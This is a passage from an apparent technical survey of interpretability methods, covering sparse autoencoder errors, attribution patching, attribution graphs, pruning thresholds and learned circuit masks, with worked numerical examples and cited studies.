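By this measure, the more careful synthetic activations looked almost real. But the plateaus around both kinds of synthetic activations were less flat than those around real ones. The SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of this difference, so the synthetic activations seem to lack some relationship among the latents. A list of latents and their strengths does not show which combinations are normal for the model.

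The distances in the table are weaker evidence about features because every move in the experiment partly erased the starting activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap between real and random targets almost disappeared when they avoided this erasure.

Plateaus also complicate the substitution test, because an average over many tokens combines errors that stay on a plateau with errors that leave it. The average increase in loss can be small even when there are large changes on a few tokens, so a low average is not a safe reason to assume that an error is harmless on a particular prompt.

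### Training on the model's output

If the output is what matters, an SAE can learn to preserve it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted an SAE into GPT-2 small and ran the rest of the model on its reconstructions. They trained the SAE to minimize

KL divergence from the original output + φ (|z₁| + … + |z_M|)

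where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The language model's own weights stay fixed. This end-to-end SAE has no reason to reconstruct the activation except where doing so helps to preserve the output. A second version, here called end-to-end plus later layers, adds a penalty for squared error in the activations of all the layers after the SAE.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs that had similar effects on the model's loss, which was 3.139 without an SAE. All three were for the residual stream at layer 6.

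| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new kinds of SAE needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary one for the same increase in loss. For L0 between 50 and 300, they raised the loss by less than 45% of the amount that ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents did. Ordinary SAEs evidently use many of their latents to represent activity in directions that have little effect on the output, as in the earlier example of the 593 latents near one such direction.

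The first kind of end-to-end SAE has much larger errors than an ordinary SAE, even when its effect on the loss is the same. This can happen in two ways. Suppose an activation has coordinates (10, 0.5, 0) and the output is 0 × 10 + 8 × 0.5 + 8 × 0 = 4. The SAE can drop the 10 without changing the output, because that coordinate's weight is 0. It can also return (0, 0, 0.5), which gives the right output but the wrong explanation, because the output now comes from a coordinate that was zero in the original model.

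Braun and colleagues found signs of the second problem. With the end-to-end SAE in place, the model's activations in every later layer differed much more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, although the final predictions were about equally good. The model may have reached its predictions through a different computation. SAEs trained this way from different random starts also learned quite different latents. In the example, the last two coordinates can be any two numbers that add up to 0.5, so the output does not determine which solution the training finds.

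Adding the penalty on later layers largely solved both problems. The errors in later layers became about as small as an ordinary SAE's, though the errors at the SAE's own layer remained larger. Different runs also learned similar latents, and the penalty reduced efficiency only slightly. Automated labels for these latents were at least as accurate as for those of ordinary SAEs. The end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs.

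The substitution test is no longer an independent check on an SAE that was trained on the model's output. Braun and colleagues consider the objection that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, and reply that a good explanation should account for the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly. This defense is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the SAE would do as well on other kinds of text. If the model uses some activity only in rare situations, dropping it hardly affects the average KL divergence during training. An end-to-end SAE could therefore omit the activity that someone looking for rare behavior needs.

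In layer 6, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations increasingly far in the direction of the end-to-end SAEs' errors. The KL divergence stayed low until a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. The directions of these errors therefore do affect the model's output, but the effect is small until the errors reach a certain length.

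Lee and Heimersheim also expected the latents of end-to-end SAEs to affect the output more than those of ordinary SAEs. But among SAEs with similar L0, moving activations along the directions of randomly chosen inactive latents affected the output least for the plain end-to-end SAE. They suggest that its latent directions are spread more evenly through the space and so are more like random directions. They caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

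### Reducing the damage in newer SAEs

End-to-end training is expensive because every training step runs the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tried a cheaper approach on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs learned to minimize squared error as usual, and the KL divergence entered the training loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

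Karvonen recalculated α on every batch so that the two terms contributed equally. Without this adjustment, one term could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the other.

This short final stage reduced the increase in loss by 20–50%. It generally matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, but did worse with only 20 active latents. With 160 active latents, training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, so the advantage of training on the output seems to depend on how few latents the SAE can use.

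Other corrections gave similar improvements, but combining them added little. Even a rank-2 adapter, which makes only a very restricted change to the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a fault that is easy to correct. A correction this simple could not have added latents for thousands of missing features. At least half of the increase in loss also remained after the full procedure, so the fault accounts for only part of the damage.

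Lower loss did not consistently make the latents more useful. For ReLU SAEs, the final stage made the latents better both for predicting known concepts from single latents and for editing one fact at a time, but worse for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Results also differed between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to work better with a fixed SAE. This also reduces the loss, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to explain.

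Some of the damage comes from massive activations. Delisle and Tan's correction, which leaves the dominant direction out of the SAE's training, also reduces this damage. At the same TopK setting, the corrected SAEs raised the model's loss by up to 44% less than ordinary ones. The method preserves the dominant direction exactly, which matters because models use it to control attention. The comparison slightly favors the corrected SAEs, since they carry one extra number for the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, the SAEs kept 68–80% of their improvement in reconstructing the other directions in three models, and 99.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

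Delisle and Tan also checked SAEs released by other groups. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall figure. For the older Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, the two figures were nearly equal. For Qwen Scope, the ratio was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 without the roughly 0.8% of activations that were extremely large. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded such activations from training. In a substitution test that includes those tokens, the SAE has to reconstruct activations unlike any it was trained on, so the result may depend heavily on whether the researcher replaces them or leaves them unchanged.

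## Attribution thresholds in circuits and attribution graphs

Even a sparse dictionary leaves too many active latents to inspect by hand. An SAE with 64 active latents per token at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers gives about 15,000 active latents on a 20-token prompt. To explain one answer, researchers therefore filter again, keeping only the latents, neurons or connections with the largest estimated effect on that answer. The resulting explanation can mislead if the estimate for a component is wrong, or if many components with small effects matter together.

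### Estimating an effect from a gradient

The exact method is activation patching, which is resample ablation of one component at a time. If a is the component's activation on a clean prompt, a′ its activation on a corrupted prompt, and m a score such as the log-odds of the right answer, then

effect = m(a′) − m(a)

Every component needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the score at the clean value:

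estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. It is exact only if the rest of the network responds linearly.

Attention, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between token positions, is a common exception. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can draw on, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score relative to the others. Suppose s is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.00034, so the gradient estimate for a change of −10 in s is −0.0034, about 260 times too small. A cutoff could easily drop a key that gets nearly all of the attention on the clean prompt.

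Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among keys and queries in Pythia-12B. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found that attribution estimates can miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5, but an estimate that overstates the indirect part by 11% puts the total at 0.005. To guard against this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results.

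They recommend checking the highest-scoring components by actually patching them. This catches components that scored too high, but not those that wrongly fell below the cutoff. To account for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components together, which gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two values:

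estimate = (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σ ∇m(aₖ)

where a₁ to a_N are evenly spaced between a and a′. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use N = 10. In the attention example, ten slopes at scores from −2 to 7 average 0.093, so the estimate is −0.93, close to the true −0.88. A few points can still miss a steep change that lies between them.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies the idea to connections between components. The method interpolates between the clean and corrupted prompts at the input, in five steps, and collects the gradients for all connections from the same runs. This takes less compute than interpolating each component separately, but every activation in the network changes at once, so the result is not strictly the effect of changing one connection.

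Blending also allows the score to be the KL divergence from the model's normal output. On the clean prompt this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and plain attribution patching would assign every component an effect of zero. Hanna and colleagues found that, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

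Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure where the error of the plain estimate comes from. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the leading error term is

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The curvature H depends on the whole network after the component. For neurons, it was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only the nearest nonlinearity, as Kramár and colleagues do for attention, can therefore leave errors from later layers.

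Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the score is 5, so the estimate is clearly suspect. Adding the correction only moves it from −0.003 to −0.020, because the curve's shape at s = 8 gives little information about the steep part further down. For large changes like this one, they split the correction into several steps. Five steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of that size.

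### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build circuits out of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs on three activations in every layer: the attention output, the residual stream, and the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and a score that compares the log-probabilities of the two verb forms. The procedure has four steps:

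1. Write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, and treat every latent and every error, at each token position, as a node.
2. Estimate each node's effect on the score and average it over the prompt pairs.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
4. Select the connections between them with a second threshold.

Averaging can hide a node before the threshold applies. If a node raises the score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before they average.

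To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues mean-ablated all nodes outside it, except those in the earliest layers, which often respond to specific words that may not recur in the test prompts. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favors the latent circuit because it includes error nodes. Each counts as one node but is a whole vector, which can carry a great deal of information, while a neuron is a single number.

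They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance a circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage, probably because each of these errors concerns only what one layer adds, while a residual-stream error includes whatever the SAE misses from all the layers so far. Removing the SAE errors caused this damage even though they made up only 1–15% of the variance.

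Marks and colleagues describe in detail a circuit for prompts like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". They set the node threshold at 0.1 to keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand. This left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some latents in the circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a phrase or clause describing the subject, and others promote matching verb forms.

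These steps may well be real, since ablating a few of the strongest nodes eliminated the model's performance across the agreement tasks, even with all the error nodes left in place. But the 86 nodes alone recover only about a fifth of that performance, so they are not enough to produce the behavior.

### How an attribution graph is built

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain a model's computation on single prompts instead of whole tasks. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model. Instead of SAEs, they used transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse latents. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million latents, with an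 average of 88 active per token, and its normalized squared error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model and record three things: its attention weights, the factors by which it rescales activations between layers, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. They hold all of these fixed. The influence of one latent on another is then linear, and an edge in the graph is the source's activation times a fixed weight:

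A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

The edges entering a latent, including those from input tokens and error nodes, sum to its pre-activation. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past them.

### Why the graph matches the model exactly

If an MLP's true output is y and the transcoder predicts ŷ, the error node holds y − ŷ. Adding the error to the prediction always gives y, so every layer receives the same input as in the original model, and the final output is the same too. This match is not evidence that the latents explain anything, because a transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, and its error nodes would hold the MLPs' entire outputs.

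It also holds only for the prompt that supplied the errors, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Suppose an MLP returns 4 on that prompt and the transcoder predicts 3, so the error node holds 1. If the MLP would return 6 on another prompt and the transcoder predicts 3.5, adding the fixed error gives 4.5 instead of 6.

Without the error nodes, the replacement model often chooses a different next token from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output and let attention run as usual. With the largest dictionary, this model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, where many next tokens are obvious.

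In some graphs, error nodes hide what a researcher is looking for. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal latents.

### How errors accumulate across layers

A transcoder's errors in one layer change the input to the next layer's transcoder. That transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, so it now receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and its own errors tend to grow. An average error of 11.5% can therefore leave only half of the predictions unchanged.

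Fixed error nodes remove the accumulated error on the original prompt, but it returns when a researcher intervenes on the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version used to build the graph, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over the following layers, especially in the size of the effect. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

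The graphs do better over short distances. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the real model. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because an ablation with attention fixed must reproduce direct connections almost exactly. Indirect effects are therefore a better test of the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that setting latents to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their original strength. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If so, other latents or the error nodes carry some of the same information, and a test that sets a latent to zero understates how much the model depends on it.

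### Completeness and replacement scores

To measure how much of a graph consists of errors, Ameisen and colleagues first convert the edges into shares. They take absolute values and divide each edge by the total entering the same node. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence of one node on another, along routes of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output receives 3 from a latent and 1 from an error node, and the latent receives 2 from an input token and 2 from another error node. The latent then has 75% of the influence on the output. Half of that comes from the token, so the token has 37.5% and the two error nodes together have 62.5%. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes, here 0.375. The completeness score is the share of edges that don't start in an error node, with each edge weighted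 by its influence on the output. The edges from the latent and the token have weights of 0.75 and 0.375, which add up to 1.125 out of a total of 1.75, so the score is 0.64.

On one prompt for the 18-layer model, which ends in "available via" and continues with "telephone", the scores were as follows:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

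The completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores differ widely because an error anywhere along a route removes that route from the replacement score. On another prompt, the average route had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, 60% is left after 2.3 steps. If each step keeps 78%, 40% is left after 3.7 steps. These rough figures are close to the reported scores, so most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage seems to come from shorter routes.

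Shorter paths can be less faithful. In a graph about Copenhagen, the cross-layer transcoder merged a long chain of latents into a single step, which would misrepresent the model if it actually builds up the concept layer by layer.

The replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence is attributed to error nodes. Scores with the same names can measure different things in other work. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts only influence through latents that its method has placed in a named group.

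### Pruning by cumulative influence

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the influence among the remaining nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between preserving important paths and keeping the graph readable.

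The completeness score after pruning treats everything removed as error. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, it changed with the node threshold as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that keeps 80% of the influence therefore does not explain 80% of the computation. Some of the nodes that survive pruning may be error nodes. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether a model's code is correct, adds up the influence of the surviving error nodes to estimate how much of the computation is unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential latents to save memory, then applies the 80% and 98% thresholds.

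Neither score measures what the graph leaves out by design, so a graph could score well on both and still lack the most important step. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show which information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step runs through attention.

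Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when a question is about someone well known. The suppressed latents are then at zero, so they have no node, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

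### Many weak nodes

A fixed cutoff and a cumulative one can give very different circuits. Suppose ten nodes contribute 0.5 each to an answer and 500 nodes contribute 0.01 each, so each group supplies half of the total effect of 10. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 keeps only the ten strong nodes. A cumulative cutoff of 80% keeps those ten and 300 of the weak ones. The shorter list is far easier to read, and every node on it matters, but it doesn't show that half of the effect is missing.

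The number of nodes that a cumulative threshold keeps therefore depends on how evenly influence is spread. In the attribution graphs that *DifFRACT* (2026) reports for an image-generating model, an 80% threshold kept a median of 310 nodes for latents in the image-processing part and 493 for those in the text-processing part, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence in the image part was concentrated in fewer nodes.

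Real attribution distributions have no sharp line between strong and weak nodes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured attribution in a further-trained copy of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Of the 1,612 SAE latents active at the relevant words, 48 carried half of the total attribution, 193 carried 80% and 343 carried 90%. The other 1,269 carried the remaining 10%. A typical latent among the top 48 had about 130 times the attribution of a typical latent among those 1,269.

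Leaving out such a tail may change little if its members have unrelated effects, some positive and some negative. It can matter more if the effects all go in the same direction, because a later part of the network can add them up.

### Weak latents in a study of introspection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a clear example of weak latents acting together. The study adds a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream of the open model Gemma3-27B, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. With the injection at layer 37 of 62, the model says yes in a little under 40% of cases. In the standard set-up, it never says yes without an injection.

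Transcoders revealed two groups of latents behind this behavior. In later layers, a small number of "gates" promote the answer "No". In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates.

The experiments reset latents to the values they have without an injection, over 100 concepts with ten trials each. Resetting fewer than 200 gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting about 441,000 evidence carriers cut it from 38.6% to 13.8%, but the decline was gradual and no small subset was responsible. The total effects are similar, but the average effect per latent is at least 2,600 times smaller for the carriers. Because the carriers act through the gates, the two drops overlap and cannot be added.

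The study selected the gates by ranking latents by their effect on the answer. A graph limited to these top latents would show what keeps the model answering "No" but not how the injection overcomes it, the step a study of introspection most needs to explain. The same ranking also picked out latents that the model did not need, since resetting the 200 that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection.

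Resetting 441,000 latents undoes much of what the injection changed, so we should expect some loss of detection whatever their role. The effect on the most important gate is better evidence of that role. For six example concepts, resetting the carriers roughly doubled the gate's activation, while resetting control latents with weak attribution barely changed it. Other parts of the activations must also contribute, because copying the carriers' activations into runs without an injection raised detection only to about 10.5%.

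### How circuits change with the threshold and the data

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between models. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small, one in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to make prediction harder. Both still solved the task with Mary and John more than 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections a circuit needed to reach a given faithfulness.

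| Faithfulness required | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model appears to have the simpler mechanism at the 70% threshold, but at 95% its circuit needs about half of all connections, eight times as many as the adversarially trained model's. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the exact crossing points are uncertain, but the other adversarially trained models that passed the robustness checks also had smaller circuits than the ordinary model at 90% and 95%. A circuit of 1,000 connections for the ordinary model would leave out many weak connections that together account for the last 10–15% of the behavior.

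Circuits also depend on which prompts a researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt of the same task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For gradient estimates of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

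They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, on three tasks and three models. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. Circuits varied less when the researchers reworded the prompts (0.80) or generated new datasets (0.79).

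Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switching between two gradient estimates reduced the index to 0.07 on the task with Mary and John. The two circuits had only nine and six connections, with one in common. The nine-connection circuit also disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. These results are better evidence that the search failed on this task than that the model has several equally good circuits for it.

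A low overlap can also come from the weak nodes alone. In the example with ten strong and 500 weak nodes, suppose small measurement errors decide which 300 weak nodes are kept at the 80% threshold. Two samples of prompts would then share the ten strong nodes and, on average, 180 weak ones, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.44. A cutoff of 0.05 would select the same ten nodes both times, giving an index of 1, but it would leave out half of the effect. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all connections equally and that a weighted one might reveal a stable core.

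High overlap does not guarantee a faithful circuit either. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from plain gradients and from integrated gradients both shared most of their components with circuits found by direct intervention, but the plain-gradient circuits were less faithful on several tasks. Missing a few important connections can make a circuit less faithful even when it shares most of the others.

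## Learned masks that find small circuits

Gradient-based scores estimate each component's effect separately, with the rest of the network intact, but a circuit has to work with most of the network removed. A learned mask accounts for this by jointly training all the decisions about which components to keep. Masks find much smaller circuits than scores do, but training can also produce a set of deletions that gets the right answer through a different mechanism than the full model uses.

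### How a mask is trained

The model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers attach a gate mᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, to each component (a node) or to each connection between components (an edge). If aᵢ is the original activation and cᵢ is the fill-in value, later layers receive

mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ

A gate at 1 changes nothing, and a gate at 0 ablates the component. Training adjusts the gates to minimize

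L = task loss + λ × (number of open gates)

The task loss measures how badly the masked model does on a set of prompts. It can be the loss on the right answer or the KL divergence from the full model's output. If closing a gate raises the task loss by 0.001, training closes it when λ is 0.002 and leaves it open when λ is 0.0005.

The gates have to end up at 0 or 1, because a half-open gate doesn't settle whether the component belongs to the circuit. A strict switch has no usable gradient, though, which is the same problem that SAE thresholds pose. One common solution is to make the gates random during training. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and compute

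s = σ([log u − log(1 − u) + log α] / 0.66)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is the number that training adjusts. The second line stretches the range slightly and cuts off both ends, so many draws land exactly on 0 or 1. With log α = 0, the gate is fully closed in 17% of draws and fully open in another 17%. With log α = 3, it is fully closed in 1% and fully open in 80%. Small changes in α shift these probabilities smoothly, which gives training a gradient to follow. After training, a fixed cutoff sets every gate to either fully open or fully closed.

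### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on edges. In an ordinary transformer this is impossible, because every component reads the same running sum and cannot ignore one earlier component while others still read it. They therefore store each component's output separately and assemble a different input for each reader i:

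input to i = Σ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

The sum runs over all earlier components j. The gate zⱼᵢ belongs to the edge from j to i, yⱼ is j's output on the normal prompt, and ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. The task loss is the KL divergence from the full model's output. Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble removing enough edges with edge gates alone, so they also gave each node a gate that closes all its outgoing edges at once.

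On the Mary and John task, which used 30 sentence templates, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to match GPT-2 small's output equally well. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. Few other networks have a known circuit to check against, although these two probably have less redundancy than a trained model.

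The method also scales to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail. Circuits with about 0.04% of those edges, or roughly 1,550, matched the full model's performance at evaluating Boolean expressions. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with worked examples. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its edges with the larger one, and each also did well on the other type of prompt.

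The choice of task loss strongly affects how closely a circuit's output matches the model's. Haider and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small, including DiscoGP, which trains its masks on the task itself and not to match the model's full output. DiscoGP's circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 93.1% of prompts, but its predictions had a KL divergence of 6.7 from GPT-2's, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. This means that tokens to which GPT-2 gives high probability are typically about 800 times less likely under DiscoGP's circuit.

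### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model as well as the search for circuits. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

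The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they trained gates on individual nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the residual-stream entries that each layer reads or writes. Each gate is either fully open or fully closed in the forward pass, but the backward pass uses the gradient of an S-shaped curve. Closing a gate fixes its node at its average activation over the training text. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

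At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Learned masks also gave much smaller circuits than selecting the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores.

Some circuits were small enough to read in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit leaves out.

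Gao and colleagues tested these circuits in two further ways. When they ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task dropped severely, so the nodes are necessary as well as sufficient. They also used one circuit to predict a failure. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is their best evidence for that circuit because it concerns the full model's behavior on inputs not used in the pruning.

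They acknowledge that their circuits do not meet causal scrubbing, a stricter standard which requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on other text without affecting the result. In early experiments, this standard was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help, which would make circuits look too large rather than too small.

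They also argue that filling in activations from a paired prompt can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them never disturbs the step that copies the name, and a circuit without that step still passes the test.

The defense of mean ablation is reasonable when the deletions are chosen without regard to the result. But mask training tries many sets of deletions and keeps the ones that help, so it can select even rare combinations that help by chance.

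### How removal can manufacture an answer

Suppose three components contribute +2, +3 and −3 to the score of the right answer, so the total is 2. A mask that keeps just the +2 also gives 2, because the +3 and −3 cancel. Dropping only the −3 gives 5, and dropping only the +3 gives −1, so both components affect the answer even though the circuit matches the model without them.

Deleting components can also produce an answer that the full model does not give. If the contributions are +2, +3 and −6, the total is −1 and the model gets the answer wrong. Dropping the −6 raises the total to 5. With 40 components there are about a trillion possible subsets, and training can pick one whose total happens to give the right answer. The size penalty does not prevent this, since it rewards every deletion. Ablating only some of the dropped components would show that the answer depends on the deletions, but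 a standard evaluation ablates all of them at once.

### A replication with unfaithful circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on weight-sparse models as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple stories: a dense one, and three in which between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. There were three tasks:

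- In the pronoun task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- In a simplified version of the task with Mary and John, it completes "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her" or "him".
- In the question task, it ends a sentence with a period or a question mark.

The main results mostly held up. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori then found several ways in which they did not match what the models were doing.

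Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Training on ordinary stories would not teach a model this pattern, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes at a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. Still, a small circuit that performs a task is weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for it.

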